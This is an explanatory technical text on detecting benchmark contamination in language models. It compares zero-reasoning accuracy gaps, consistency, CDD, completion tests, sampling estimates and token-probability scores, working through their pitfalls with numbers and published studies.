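Even when its written reasoning is suppressed, a model can do some arithmetic internally while producing a single token, and strong models do a lot of it. In Lan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o got 53.0% of the GSM8K reference questions right without reasoning, and GPT-5.1 got 53.7%. The models could not have memorised these answers, because the questions were new.

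Silent calculation hides a real gap in the same way as written reasoning does. It does not create a false gap by itself, because it helps on both sets. If 14% of the answers are memorised, the formula above gives a gap of 9 points for a model that can solve a third of the questions silently, about 6 points for a model at GPT-5.1's level, and 1.4 points for one that can solve 90%.

If accuracy on the reference set is high, a small gap between it and accuracy on the benchmark is poor evidence that the benchmark is clean, and the auditor should use harder questions. Liu and colleagues found that models with an empty reasoning block could answer about a fifth of grade-school problems in English and several other languages, but this ability largely disappeared on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

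Another check is whether the model gives the old answer to the changed question. A model that answers 160 to the notebook question has probably recalled the books problem, since an arithmetic error would rarely produce exactly that number. For each of three models, Liu and colleagues selected problems that the model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts with an empty reasoning block. They then changed one number in each problem and let the model try ten more times. In English, the old answer reappeared for 27% to 32% of the problems.

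They treat this as an upper limit on memorisation, because about 10% of the changes left the correct answer unchanged. Ten attempts also give a model ten chances to give the old answer by luck, so an audit with one greedy answer per question should produce fewer false alarms. A low rate would not rule out memorisation, because Lan and colleagues' reference questions have a new story as well as new numbers, and the new story alone may keep the model from recalling the old answer.

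### If there are no numbers to change

The construction works for mathematics and much of physics, chemistry and finance, but not for history, where changing the facts usually produces a different question that may be much easier or harder.

For multiple-choice questions, *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which becomes the correct choice. A memorised answer is no longer listed, so the model has to rule out every other option instead.

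This also makes the question harder for a model that has memorised nothing. Ruling out three or four options takes more work than recognising one correct answer, particularly without written reasoning. "None of the others" is also a common option in tests but seldom the right one, so a model may have learned to avoid it. Sánchez Salido and colleagues note that scores could fall below random guessing.

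A drop after the replacement is therefore not evidence of memorisation on its own. The auditor also needs to make the same replacement in multiple-choice questions on the same subject that were written after the model's training cutoff. If accuracy falls by 30 points on the benchmark and by 25 on the newer questions, only the remaining 5 points could come from memorised answers. Alternatively, people can write new questions to match the old ones, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1K. This can be done in any subject but takes far more effort. They started with 2,108 problems and kept 1,205.

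## Measuring with text alone: accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is the simplest measure for an auditor who sees only text. For question $i$, let $z_i$ be the model's zero-reasoning answer and $y_i$ the correct answer. Accuracy is the share of the $N$ questions on which the two match:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[z_i = y_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The auditor subtracts the model's accuracy on the reference set from its accuracy on the benchmark. A model that gets 210 of 500 benchmark questions and 165 of 500 reference questions right has accuracies of 42% and 33%, a gap of 9 percentage points.

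### Reading the answer out of the reply

A script has to find the answer in the model's reply and then decide whether it is equivalent to the correct one. If the correct answer is 1/2, then 0.5 and "one half" are right too, but a script that compares characters marks both wrong.

Scripts usually try several patterns in turn. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) uses a script that looks for a number after four hash signs, then a boxed number, then the words "the answer is", and finally takes the last number in the reply. It found an answer in more than 99.9% of replies, but the number it extracts can be the wrong one. From "160 pages in each of the 6 books", the last rule would extract 6.

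These errors can be large. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 open-weight models to end their replies with "Final answer:". They compared pattern matching with a language model's verdicts, which agreed with human raters 97.5% of the time. On open-ended mathematics, Llama-3 70B broke the format in over 60% of its replies, and pattern matching understated its accuracy by 30 points. The error was only 5 points for the much smaller Llama-3 8B, so an auditor can't assume that a more capable model is easier to score. Prefilling the reply up to the opening of the answer box avoids most of these format errors.

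A parsing fault that affects both sets of questions equally mostly cancels out of the comparison, but one that affects the reference set more looks like memorisation.

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found a false gap of this kind between languages. They tested models on MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems and their translations into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but 80.0% in French. The scoring script, from a widely used public version of the test, treated a full stop as a decimal point, so it read 2.000, a way of writing two thousand in French, as 2. Fixing the number parsing raised the French score by about 10 points, and correcting faulty questions raised it by another 8.4. The gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions.

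The same thing could happen in a memorisation audit. Changing the numbers in a question might move its answer from 960 to 1,350, and a script that stops reading at the comma would extract 1. If this happened to 3% of the reference questions, and the model answered a third of those correctly, the script would create a gap of one percentage point that memorisation did not cause.

The auditor can catch most such faults by running the script on the correct answers to both sets, written in several formats. After the test, a sample of the replies that the script marked wrong is also worth reading.

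### Refusals and unreadable replies

A model told to answer immediately may refuse, or reply with something that contains no answer. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) counts such replies as wrong, along with requests that crash or time out. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves unreadable replies out of the accuracy calculation. In a manual check of 500 replies, its script failed on 1.3%, most often because the model had given several contradictory answers.

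Whether unreadable replies are counted as wrong or left out matters when one set has more of them than the other. Suppose each set has 500 questions and the model gets 30% of the readable ones right, but 10 benchmark replies and 40 reference replies are unreadable. Counting those as wrong gives accuracies of 29.4% on the benchmark and 27.6% on the reference set, a gap of 1.8 points, while leaving them out gives 30% on both.

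Leaving out unanswered questions can also mislead, because models may fail to answer mainly on hard questions. The set with more failures would then keep a larger share of easy questions, and accuracy on it would look too high. Dropping the whole pair is safer, as it is with replies that break the no-reasoning rule. The auditor should count refusals separately and repeat any request that timed out.

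### Three measures called consistency

Lan and colleagues define consistency as agreement between the zero-reasoning answer $z_i$ and the answer after full reasoning, $f_i$:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[z_i = f_i]$$

The formula doesn't use $y_i$, so the reference questions don't need correct answers either. However, the model has to generate an extra reply per question, which is long because it includes written-out reasoning.

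Other researchers use "consistency", or a similar word, for different things. Self-consistency is agreement among the final answers when the auditor asks the same question several times with random sampling. One way to measure it is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Another measure compares the full text of the sampled replies, including the wording of the reasoning.

The table uses invented replies to four questions to show how the three can disagree. Two are the book and notebook problems, and the other two are adapted from a reasoning test that Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) used in *LogProber*. In one, a scarf costs €210 more than a hat and the two cost €220 together, so the hat costs €5, although €10 is a tempting answer. In the other, 8 carpenters repair 8 tables in 8 hours, so 80 carpenters also need 8 hours to repair 80 tables.

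| Question | Correct answer | Zero-reasoning answer | Answer after full reasoning | Final answers in five samples with reasoning | Wording of the five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160, 160, 160, 160, 160 | Varied |
| Notebooks | 270 | 250 | 270 | 270, 270, 270, 270, 270 | Nearly identical |
| Scarf and hat | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 5 | Varied |
| Carpenters | 8 | 8 | 80 | 80, 80, 8, 10, 1 | Varied |

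On the scarf question, the model gives the same tempting wrong answer with and without reasoning, so it is consistent but inaccurate. On the notebook question, its five samples give the same answer in nearly the same words, but it scores 0 for consistency because its answer without reasoning was different. On the carpenters question, it answers correctly without reasoning and incorrectly with it, so it scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for consistency.

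Many scripts store a missing answer as an empty value, and two empty values count as equal. A model that refuses twice would then look perfectly consistent, so the script has to treat a missing answer as a disagreement or drop the pair.

### Why consistency gets noisier on hard benchmarks

If the answer after full reasoning is correct, matching it is the same as being correct. Consistency and accuracy can therefore differ only on questions where full reasoning fails:

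$$\text{consistency} - \text{accuracy} = P(z = f \neq y) - P(z = y \neq f)$$

Here $P$ is the share of questions for which the statement in brackets holds. The first term covers questions like the one about the scarf and hat, where the model gives the same wrong answer twice. The second term covers questions like the one about the carpenters, where only the immediate answer is right.

With full reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math solved about 96% of the GSM8K reference questions, so accuracy and consistency could differ by at most about 4 points. Lan and colleagues found them within 0.3 points of each other on both the reference questions and the reworded ones. Consistency was 42.1% on the reworded questions and 32.9% on the reference questions, so an auditor without the correct answers would have found almost the same gap between the two sets.

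Omni-MATH is much harder. The same model solved only 24% of the half that Lan and colleagues held out, so the formula no longer keeps the two measures close. The table shows the fine-tuned model's results on 1,000 questions from the other half, which it had been trained on in paraphrased form.

| | Benchmark | Reference set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 26.7% | 16.7% | 10.0 points |
| Consistency | 28.7% | 23.8% | 4.9 points |

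The gap between the benchmark and the reference set is only half as large in consistency as in accuracy. Consistency exceeds accuracy by 7.1 points on the reference set but by only 2 points on the benchmark. The model must therefore have given the same wrong answer twice on at least 7.1% of the reference questions. The difference is probably smaller on the benchmark because the model recalled some correct answers immediately but reached wrong ones when it reasoned, and those questions don't count as consistent.

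Accuracy is therefore the better choice when the correct answers are available. If they are secret, the auditor can still use consistency, but a small gap on a hard benchmark is weak evidence of whether the model memorised it.

### CDD: looking for nearly identical texts

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, proposed a test based on the wording of repeated replies. They called it CDD, for Contamination Detection via output Distribution. Unlike the zero-reasoning test, it lets the model write a full reply and, in its original form, has no reference set. For each question, the auditor:

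1. generates one reply with greedy decoding
2. samples 50 more replies at a temperature of 0.8
3. computes the token edit distance between each sample and the greedy reply, which is the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other
4. counts a sample as close if this distance is at most 5% of the length of the longest sample, with the length capped at 100 tokens
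5. flags the question as contaminated if more than 1% of the samples are close.

With $s_0$ as the greedy reply, $s_1$ to $s_n$ as the samples, $\text{ED}$ as the edit distance and $l$ as the capped maximum length, the score is

$$\text{Peak} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{ED}(s_i, s_0) \le 0.05\, l]$$

Suppose the greedy reply to the books problem is "Jack has 12 × 80 = 960 pages in total, so each book has 960 / 6 = 160 pages." The longest sample has 40 tokens, so a sample counts as close if it differs from the greedy reply by at most two edits. One sample differs only in starting with "There are" instead of "Jack has". If each word is one token, that is two edits, so the sample is close. Another sample reads "Each book is 12 / 6 = 2 inches thick, which is 2 × 80 = 160 pages." It gives the same answer but needs more than a dozen edits, so it is not close. If 18 of the 50 samples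 are close, the score is 18/50 = 0.36 and CDD flags the question.

A single close sample out of 50 would have exceeded the threshold of 0.01, because 1/50 is 0.02. The threshold makes sense only if models that haven't memorised a reply almost never repeat it. Dong and colleagues support this by calculating that a model that gives each token of a text a probability of 0.95 has a $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, chance of reproducing 100 tokens in a row.

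The result depends heavily on the probability per token. At 0.99, the chance for 100 tokens is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, and a model can assign probabilities that high without having memorised anything. Yax and colleagues illustrate this objection with the sequence 17817817817817817. Many models continue it with an 8 almost every time, though they are very unlikely to have seen that exact question. High confidence can come from memory or from an easy pattern, and the two can't be told apart from the replies alone.

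They also tested the objection on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 on part of MMLU's test questions and another copy on none of them. CDD classified both copies as contaminated, including on questions that neither had seen during fine-tuning. Yax and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5 is newer than MMLU, so it might have seen the questions before fine-tuning. Still, the multiple-choice format alone could explain much of the result. When replies are shorter than 20 tokens, 5% of the length is less than one token, so only exact copies count as close. For one-letter replies, CDD just measures how often the model picks the same option.

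Differences in confidence also make Dong and colleagues' audit of ChatGPT harder to interpret. They used stricter settings, which counted only exact copies and required more than 20% of the samples to match. CDD flagged 24% of the tasks in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, for an older version of ChatGPT and 41% for a newer one. It flagged none of 90 programming problems published after the models' training data ended. But ChatGPT solved 61% to 72% of HumanEval and at most 8% of the new problems, so lower confidence on the new problems could also explain why CDD flagged none of them.

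To separate the two explanations, Dong and colleagues also rewrote the HumanEval tasks, partly by translating them into German, French and Chinese. The share of flagged tasks fell to about 10% for both versions. This is better evidence of memorisation, but it isn't conclusive, because ChatGPT also solved fewer of the rewritten tasks (between 43% and 47%), and lower confidence may account for some of the drop in flagged tasks.

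CDD can also miss contamination. Lan and colleagues point out that developers now often train models with reinforcement learning, which can reward varied reasoning, so a model may remember an answer and still word its replies differently each time. *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) found that small models could learn from leaked questions without repeating themselves. It also found that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, beat CDD whenever either method did better than guessing.

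An auditor using CDD could reduce the confidence problem by also running it on a reference set. A model that repeats itself because the questions are easy should do so on both sets, so a higher rate of repetition on the benchmark would be some evidence of memorisation, provided the two sets are equally difficult.

### Asking the model to complete the question

Other text-only tests check whether the model has memorised the question. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a benchmark question and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the original.

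Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each question and sampled 16 continuations. They scored the best continuation with ROUGE-L, which measures text overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The overlap was 0.551 on the original GSM8K questions but only 0.213 on paraphrases. They used paraphrases as the altered test questions because the model had trained on the originals. The low score suggests that the test would also miss a model that trained on paraphrases and was then tested on the originals.

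Masking single words avoids the need for a long verbatim continuation. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to find words that are hard to guess from context, hid them one at a time, and asked the target model to fill them in. GPT-3.5 recovered 17% of such words in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 90% after they fine-tuned it on GPQA.

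Both tests can show that a model has seen a question, but the model may not have memorised the answer. When Yax and colleagues trained a model on questions without their answers, it became familiar with the questions but no better at answering them.

### Estimating a hidden probability by sampling

Repeated sampling can also estimate the probability that an API hides. The auditor asks for a zero-reasoning answer $K$ times at a temperature of 1 and counts how often the correct one appears. If it appears 15 times in 50 draws, the estimate is 0.3. For a true probability $p$, the standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's random error, is

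$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

A rare answer may not appear at all. Each draw misses it with probability $1-p$, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$P(\text{at least one hit}) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) use this formula in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* to calculate how many attempts someone would need to extract a passage of training data from a model. They checked it by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed rates matched the predicted ones.

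The table gives both quantities for an answer with a probability of 0.02 and one with a probability of 0.3.

| Draws ($K$) | Standard error, $p = 0.02$ | At least one hit, $p = 0.02$ | Standard error, $p = 0.3$ | At least one hit, $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.044 | 18% | 0.145 | 97% |
| 50 | 0.020 | 64% | 0.065 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.014 | 87% | 0.046 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | over 99.9% | 0.014 | over 99.9% |

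With 50 draws, the standard error for the rarer answer is as large as the probability itself. If that answer never appears in the 50 draws, its probability could still be as high as about 0.06. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the probability takes 234 draws for the more likely answer and 4,900 for the rarer one.

An auditor who can score a supplied answer needs only one teacher-forced pass through the model per question. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) calculates the probability of a whole passage this way. Scoring 500 benchmark questions and 500 reference questions takes 1,000 passes, whereas sampling 50 answers to each question takes 50,000 requests. If only the benchmark average matters, the auditor needs fewer samples per question because the errors partly cancel.

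Greedy decoding is the better choice for a single attempt, but sampling many times can reveal memorised text that it misses. Hayes and colleagues describe a 50-token passage that a model reproduced in 16% of random draws but never with greedy decoding, because one token was only the second most likely at its position. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of 10,000 email excerpts from the training data of Pythia 2.8B, a small open-weight model, while sampling could reproduce up to 9% with enough draws.

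The estimate applies only to the temperature and other sampling settings that produced it. Some interfaces exclude unlikely tokens, so an answer can have a small probability in the model and never appear. However, sampling makes equivalent answers easy to count. If the correct answer is 1/2, the auditor can count every 0.5 as a hit, whereas teacher forcing gives the probability of one spelling at a time.

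## Measuring with token probabilities: first token and whole answer

An auditor who can read token probabilities doesn't need to estimate them from samples. Lan and colleagues compute two metrics from them, both with reasoning suppressed. Write the correct answer as $K$ tokens, $t_1$ to $t_K$. First-token probability is the probability of $t_1$ after the prompt, which includes the question and any prefill:

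$$P_{\text{first}} = P(t_1 \mid \text{prompt})$$

Length-normalised answer probability uses all $K$ tokens. Let $p_k$ be the probability of $t_k$ after the prompt and the earlier answer tokens. The metric is the geometric mean of these values, which the auditor can also compute by averaging their natural logarithms and taking the exponential:

$$P_{\text{all}} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_K)^{1/K} = \exp\left(\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_K}{K}\right)$$

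The answer's perplexity has the same formula with a minus sign, so the two are inverses:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_K}{K}\right) = \frac{1}{P_{\text{all}}}$$

As with accuracy, the auditor averages each metric over the benchmark and subtracts the average over the reference set.

### The answer 160 in three tokens and in one

Suppose the answer is 160 and a model writes numbers digit by digit. After the prompt, the model gives 1 a probability of 0.50, then 6 a probability of 0.80 after the 1, and 0 a probability of 0.95 after 16. The first-token probability is 0.50. The product of the three probabilities is 0.38, and its cube root, about 0.72, is the length-normalised answer probability.

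A second model is just as likely to answer 160, but its tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, keeps 160 as a single token, which has a probability of 0.38.

| | 160 as three tokens | 160 as one token |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Product of all tokens | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Length-normalised answer probability | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Perplexity | 1.38 | 2.63 |

Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits, while Llama 3.1 keeps up to three digits together. An auditor who compared models with these tokenisers on either metric could conclude that one had memorised more, when only the tokenisers differed.

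Gaps between benchmark and reference set aren't comparable across tokenisers. Suppose memorisation doubles the probability of 160 from 0.19 to 0.38 in both models. The first model splits 160 into three digits, and its probability for the digit 1 rises from 0.25 to 0.50. The second model treats 160 as one token. First-token probability then rises by 0.25 in the first model and 0.19 in the second, while length-normalised answer probability rises by 0.15 in the first and 0.19 in the second. The auditor should therefore compare a model's benchmark score only with its own score on the reference set.

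The geometric mean also differs from the chance of sampling the answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) makes this point about length normalisation in general. In repeated samples at a temperature of 1, the first model would begin its answer with 160 about 38% of the time (the product), not 72% (the geometric mean). An auditor checking sampled estimates against teacher forcing should compare them with the product.

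### Teacher forcing step by step

To score the answer 160 on an open-weight model, the auditor:

1. puts the question into the model's chat template and starts the reply with "The final answer is:" and `\boxed{`
2. converts this prompt and the text `160}` to tokens separately, then joins the two lists
3. runs the model once on the joined list, which gives a set of logits at every position
4. turns the logits into log-probabilities with the softmax
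5. reads the log-probability of each answer token from the position just before it
6. saves the first token's probability and the exponential of the average log-probability over 1, 6 and 0.

Step 2 tokenises the prompt and answer separately because some tokenisers would otherwise merge the opening brace with the first character of an answer such as `\frac{1}{2}`. This also matches what happens when a model continues a prefilled reply. Neither formula includes the closing brace, but its probability is useful for a correction described below.

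Step 5 is easy to get wrong because the logits at each position predict the next token. The probability of 1 is at the opening brace, and the probability of 6 is at the 1. The auditor can check the code on questions that the model answers correctly under greedy decoding. If the model's answer has the same tokens as the correct one, each should be the most likely token at the position that predicts it. A mismatch usually means that the code reads the wrong position or uses a different prompt.

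The answer may also have several correct spellings, such as `\frac{1}{2}` and 0.5. The auditor can add the products of their token probabilities, because the model can write only one spelling as its answer. Geometric means can't be added this way, because they aren't the probabilities of the spellings and their sum could exceed 1.

### Why the two sets need answers of similar length

Multiplying token probabilities penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.90 for one token, 0.73 for three and 0.35 for ten. The geometric mean is 0.9 in all three cases.

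Later tokens are often easier to predict than earlier ones, and when they are, normalisation favours long answers. In the example above, the geometric mean rises from 0.50 after one digit to 0.63 after two and 0.72 after three.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found both effects in text generated by Llama 3.1 8B. They took 2,000 random examples from each of several translation, summarisation and mathematics datasets and fitted a straight line to the model's uncertainty against output length. Uncertainty rose with length when measured by raw sequence probability but fell when measured by perplexity, even though perplexity already corrects for length. To remove the trend, they subtract the fitted line from the uncertainty scores. They scored whole generated texts, which are much longer than a boxed number, so the size of the effect may differ in an audit.

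If the benchmark answers and reference answers differ in length, their scores can differ without memorisation. With the digit probabilities above, three-digit benchmark answers would score 0.72 and two-digit reference answers would score 0.63. This false gap of 0.09 is about as large as the real gap Lan and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-Math on reworded GSM8K questions (0.498 against 0.412). If only one benchmark answer in ten had the extra digit, the false gap would be about 0.009.

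Answers that look similar in length can have different numbers of tokens, so the auditor should count tokens with the tested model's tokeniser. An answer that changes from 960 to 1350 goes from three tokens to four in Qwen2.5 and from one to two in Llama 3.1. The auditor can replace pairs with unequal token counts, or repeat the comparison on only the pairs with equal counts. When the counts are equal and the answers are short, the raw product of the token probabilities is a reasonable alternative to their geometric mean.

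### When the first token reveals little about the answer

If a model writes numbers digit by digit, first-token probability gives credit for wrong answers that start with the right digit. For example, when the correct answer is 160 pages per book, a model that assigns nearly all its probability to 180 still gives the first digit, 1, a probability close to 1, and so gets a nearly perfect score.

This probably explains much of the gap in Lan and colleagues' results between Qwen2.5-Math's average first-token probability on the GSM8K reference questions (0.488) and its accuracy on them (33.2%).

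The problem is worst for small digits, because models produce them too often. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, trace this bias to the training text, where numbers follow Benford's law, under which a number starts with the digit $d$ with probability $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$. That is 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. They built seven sets of arithmetic tasks in which every digit was equally common in the correct answers, and the models they tested still wrote small digits too often. In Mistral-7B's wrong answers, the bias was even stronger at the first incorrect digit.

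An auditor can detect the fault by counting how many of the model's wrong written answers share a first digit with the correct answer. To correct for an imbalance in first digits between the sets, the auditor can average the scores separately for each first digit, then combine the averages using the same weights for both sets. This removes the advantage of a set with more answers that begin with 1, but the metric still credits 180 when the correct answer is 160. To prevent that, the auditor needs to score the whole answer.

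The first token can also be a space. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", many models continue with a space before the answer. *Mind the Gap* (2025) shows that Llama 3.1 encodes "D" and " D" as two different tokens, but encodes a space before a digit as a separate token. So if the auditor scores " 160" after "Answer:", the first token is the space, which is almost certain on every question. If the auditor scores "160" instead, the answer starts with a digit where the model would normally produce a space, so the first token's probability is close to zero.

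Either mistake makes first-token probabilities nearly the same for all questions, with almost no gap between the sets. In multiple-choice tests, the choice of token does less harm but still matters. *Mind the Gap* compared the two conventions on 15 open-weight models. Accuracy differed by at most 2.5 points on MMLU, but by more than 11 points for one model on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference.

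Lan and colleagues' prefill avoids the problem for plain numbers, because it ends with an opening brace and the answer follows directly. For a fraction, however, the first token may be a backslash or the formatting command `\frac`, and either would be the same for 1/2 and 3/5. The auditor can add this shared formatting to the prefill and score the first digit after it. This gives the model a hint about the form of the answer, so both questions in a pair need the same prefill.

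### When formatting or a missing end distorts the whole answer

Whole-answer scoring includes every token, and some tokens are almost certain whatever the answer is, which raises the geometric mean. Suppose the tokeniser splits the answer `\frac{3}{5}` into six tokens. The model gives `\frac` a probability of 0.60, the 3 a probability of 0.30, the 5 a probability of 0.50, and each of the three brace tokens a probability of about 1. The product is about 0.09, so the geometric mean is 0.67 over all six tokens but 0.45 over the three informative ones.

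Predictable formatting tokens raise the scores of both sets and usually shrink the gap between them. They can also create a gap if only one set contains many fractions. The auditor can spot these tokens by printing the average probability at each position for a sample of answers, and can correct for them by feeding them to the model as usual but leaving them out of the average.

Lan and colleagues report two average answer probabilities for their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math on the contaminated half of Omni-MATH. One table gives 0.305, and another gives 0.587 for 1,000 questions. First-token probability is almost the same in both tables, at 0.334 and 0.342. They don't explain why the answer probabilities differ. One possibility is that the second calculation included predictable tokens after the answer, which would raise the whole-answer metric and leave the first-token probability unchanged.

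The opposite mistake is to ignore where the answer ends. Pimentel and Meister (2024) point out in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* that a product of token probabilities is a prefix probability, the total probability of all texts that begin with those tokens. Suppose the correct answer is 16, and the model gives the digits of 160 the probabilities from the worked example. The auditor reads 0.50 for the 1 and 0.80 for the 6, which gives a geometric mean of 0.63. But after 16, the model gives a probability of 0.95 to a 0, so it would almost never stop at 16.

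The probability measured for a word can also include the probability of longer words that start with the same token. In an example from *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024), the token "mat" after "I was a" gets part of its probability from "matron".

A sign of this fault is a wrong written answer that begins with the entire correct answer, such as 160 for 16. To correct the fault, the auditor multiplies the product by the probability of the closing brace. The brace has a probability of at most 0.05 after 16, so the product falls from 0.40 to at most 0.02.

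But the closing brace is itself a predictable formatting token when the answer is right. If it has a probability of 0.98 after 160 and the auditor counts it as a fourth token, the geometric mean rises from 0.72 to 0.78. One solution is to include the brace in the product but not in the token count:

$$P_{\text{all, closed}} = \big(P(t_1, \dots, t_K \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{close} \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_K)\big)^{1/K}$$

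This gives 0.72 for 160 and at most 0.14 for 16. If the answer isn't in a box, the auditor can add the probabilities of all tokens that could end it, such as a space, a full stop or the end-of-reply marker. Pimentel and Meister's correction for words uses a similar sum over tokens that begin a new word, and it doesn't require running the model again.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

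Researchers have long graded multiple-choice tests by first-token probabilities, taking the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared these answers with the ones six chat models gave in their written responses. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders and used a trained classifier to identify the chosen option in the text.

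On opinion-survey questions, the first-token answer differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and in 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, the disagreement ranged from 9.0% to 51.4%. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on its first tokens.

The models often began with a word such as "Sure" or refused to answer. In these cases, the relative probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first token were a poor guide to what the model would write later. An example in the prompt could also distort these probabilities. After seeing a sample that ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model favoured C as its first token about 85% of the time, though its written answers were more evenly spread.

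Prefill removes most of this problem, but it works better on some models than others. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025), the most likely first token after a prefill was a valid option letter on 99.3% of MMLU questions for one model but only 41.2% for another. An auditor should therefore check that the most likely token could begin an answer. If it is a word like "To" or "Let", the model is starting to reason inside the box, and a low probability for the correct token doesn't show that the model has forgotten the answer.

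Wang and colleagues tested only first tokens and called for similar studies of whole-answer scores. Their findings concern older models in free conversation, so they justify checking the setup but not rejecting first-token probability.

A newer result is more favourable. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), Gabriel and Wang measured how concentrated a model's probability is at the first token of its answer, skipping spaces and punctuation. They tested how well this confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 2,000 short factual questions. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. First-token confidence had an average AUC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers. The difference was statistically significant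 in only three of six comparisons, so they describe the two methods as roughly equal, though first-token confidence needs one generated answer instead of eleven.

This suggests that the first token's probabilities already contain much of what an auditor would learn about the model's uncertainty from repeated sampling. It doesn't show that they can detect memorisation. A model that has never seen the benchmark question can still assign a high probability to Canberra as the capital of Australia, because thousands of documents state that fact.

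Gabriel and Wang's confidence score also doesn't use the correct answer. A model that assigns a probability of 0.97 to the digit 2 when the answer is 160 gets a high confidence score, but its first-token probability for the correct answer is at most 0.03. Gabriel and Wang warn that their method misses confident errors.

*Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) explains that a probability of 0.1 for the correct token can mean two different things. If 0.1 is the highest probability among many candidates, the prediction is uncertain. If another token has nearly all the remaining probability, the model strongly favours a different answer. The correct token's rank helps to distinguish these cases, and an auditor who already has the logits can save it alongside the probability without running the model again.

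### Scoring the question instead of the answer

Many contamination detectors measure how well the model predicts the benchmark question. This requires the model's probabilities for text the auditor supplies, and few APIs return them.

The simplest such score is the perplexity of the question. A model that has seen the text often should find it less surprising. Min-K% looks only at the least likely tokens. For a text with token probabilities $p_i$, let $M$ be the $K\%$ of tokens with the lowest probabilities. The score is their average log-probability:

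$$\text{Min-}K\% = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\log p_i$$

The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a low probability, such as an unusual name, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Take a ten-token question in which eight tokens have a probability of 0.6 and the other two have 0.01 and 0.04. With $K = 20$, the score is the average of the two lowest log probabilities, −4.61 and −3.22, which is −3.91. If training on the question raises the two low probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, the score becomes −0.80. The average log probability over all ten tokens changes much less, from −1.19 to −0.57.

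Both scores depend on the exact wording. Lan and colleagues show this with a related detector, DPCC, which compares the model's loss on a question with its loss on altered versions. A benchmark's DPCC score is the share of questions whose original wording is almost always easier for the model to predict. Both models below had trained on the original questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Original wording | Paraphrased |
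|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K | 0.420 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH | 0.730 | 0.191 |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K | 0.052 | 0.028 |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH | 0.366 | 0.104 |

DPCC flags a benchmark only when its score is above 0.85, so it missed all four contaminated benchmarks even in their original wording. A lower threshold would catch some of those, but the scores after paraphrasing show little sign of contamination.

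Paraphrasing the questions lowered the probability of the answer much less. On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math's length-normalised answer probability was 0.426 for the original questions, 0.388 for the paraphrases and 0.277 for the reference set. A paraphrase changes most of the question's tokens but not the answer, so a model that has linked the problem to its answer can still give that answer a high probability.

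Zhang and colleagues found that models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test set generally had more inflated scores on it, as measured by how much accuracy they lost on the new questions of GSM1K. The squared rank correlation was 0.36, so familiarity with the text accounted for only about a third of the variation.

### Why a confident answer is not proof of exposure

Yax and colleagues scored the question because an easy pattern, such as their sequence 17817817817817817, can make an answer predictable even if the model hasn't memorised it. The wording of a question is much harder to predict without having seen it.

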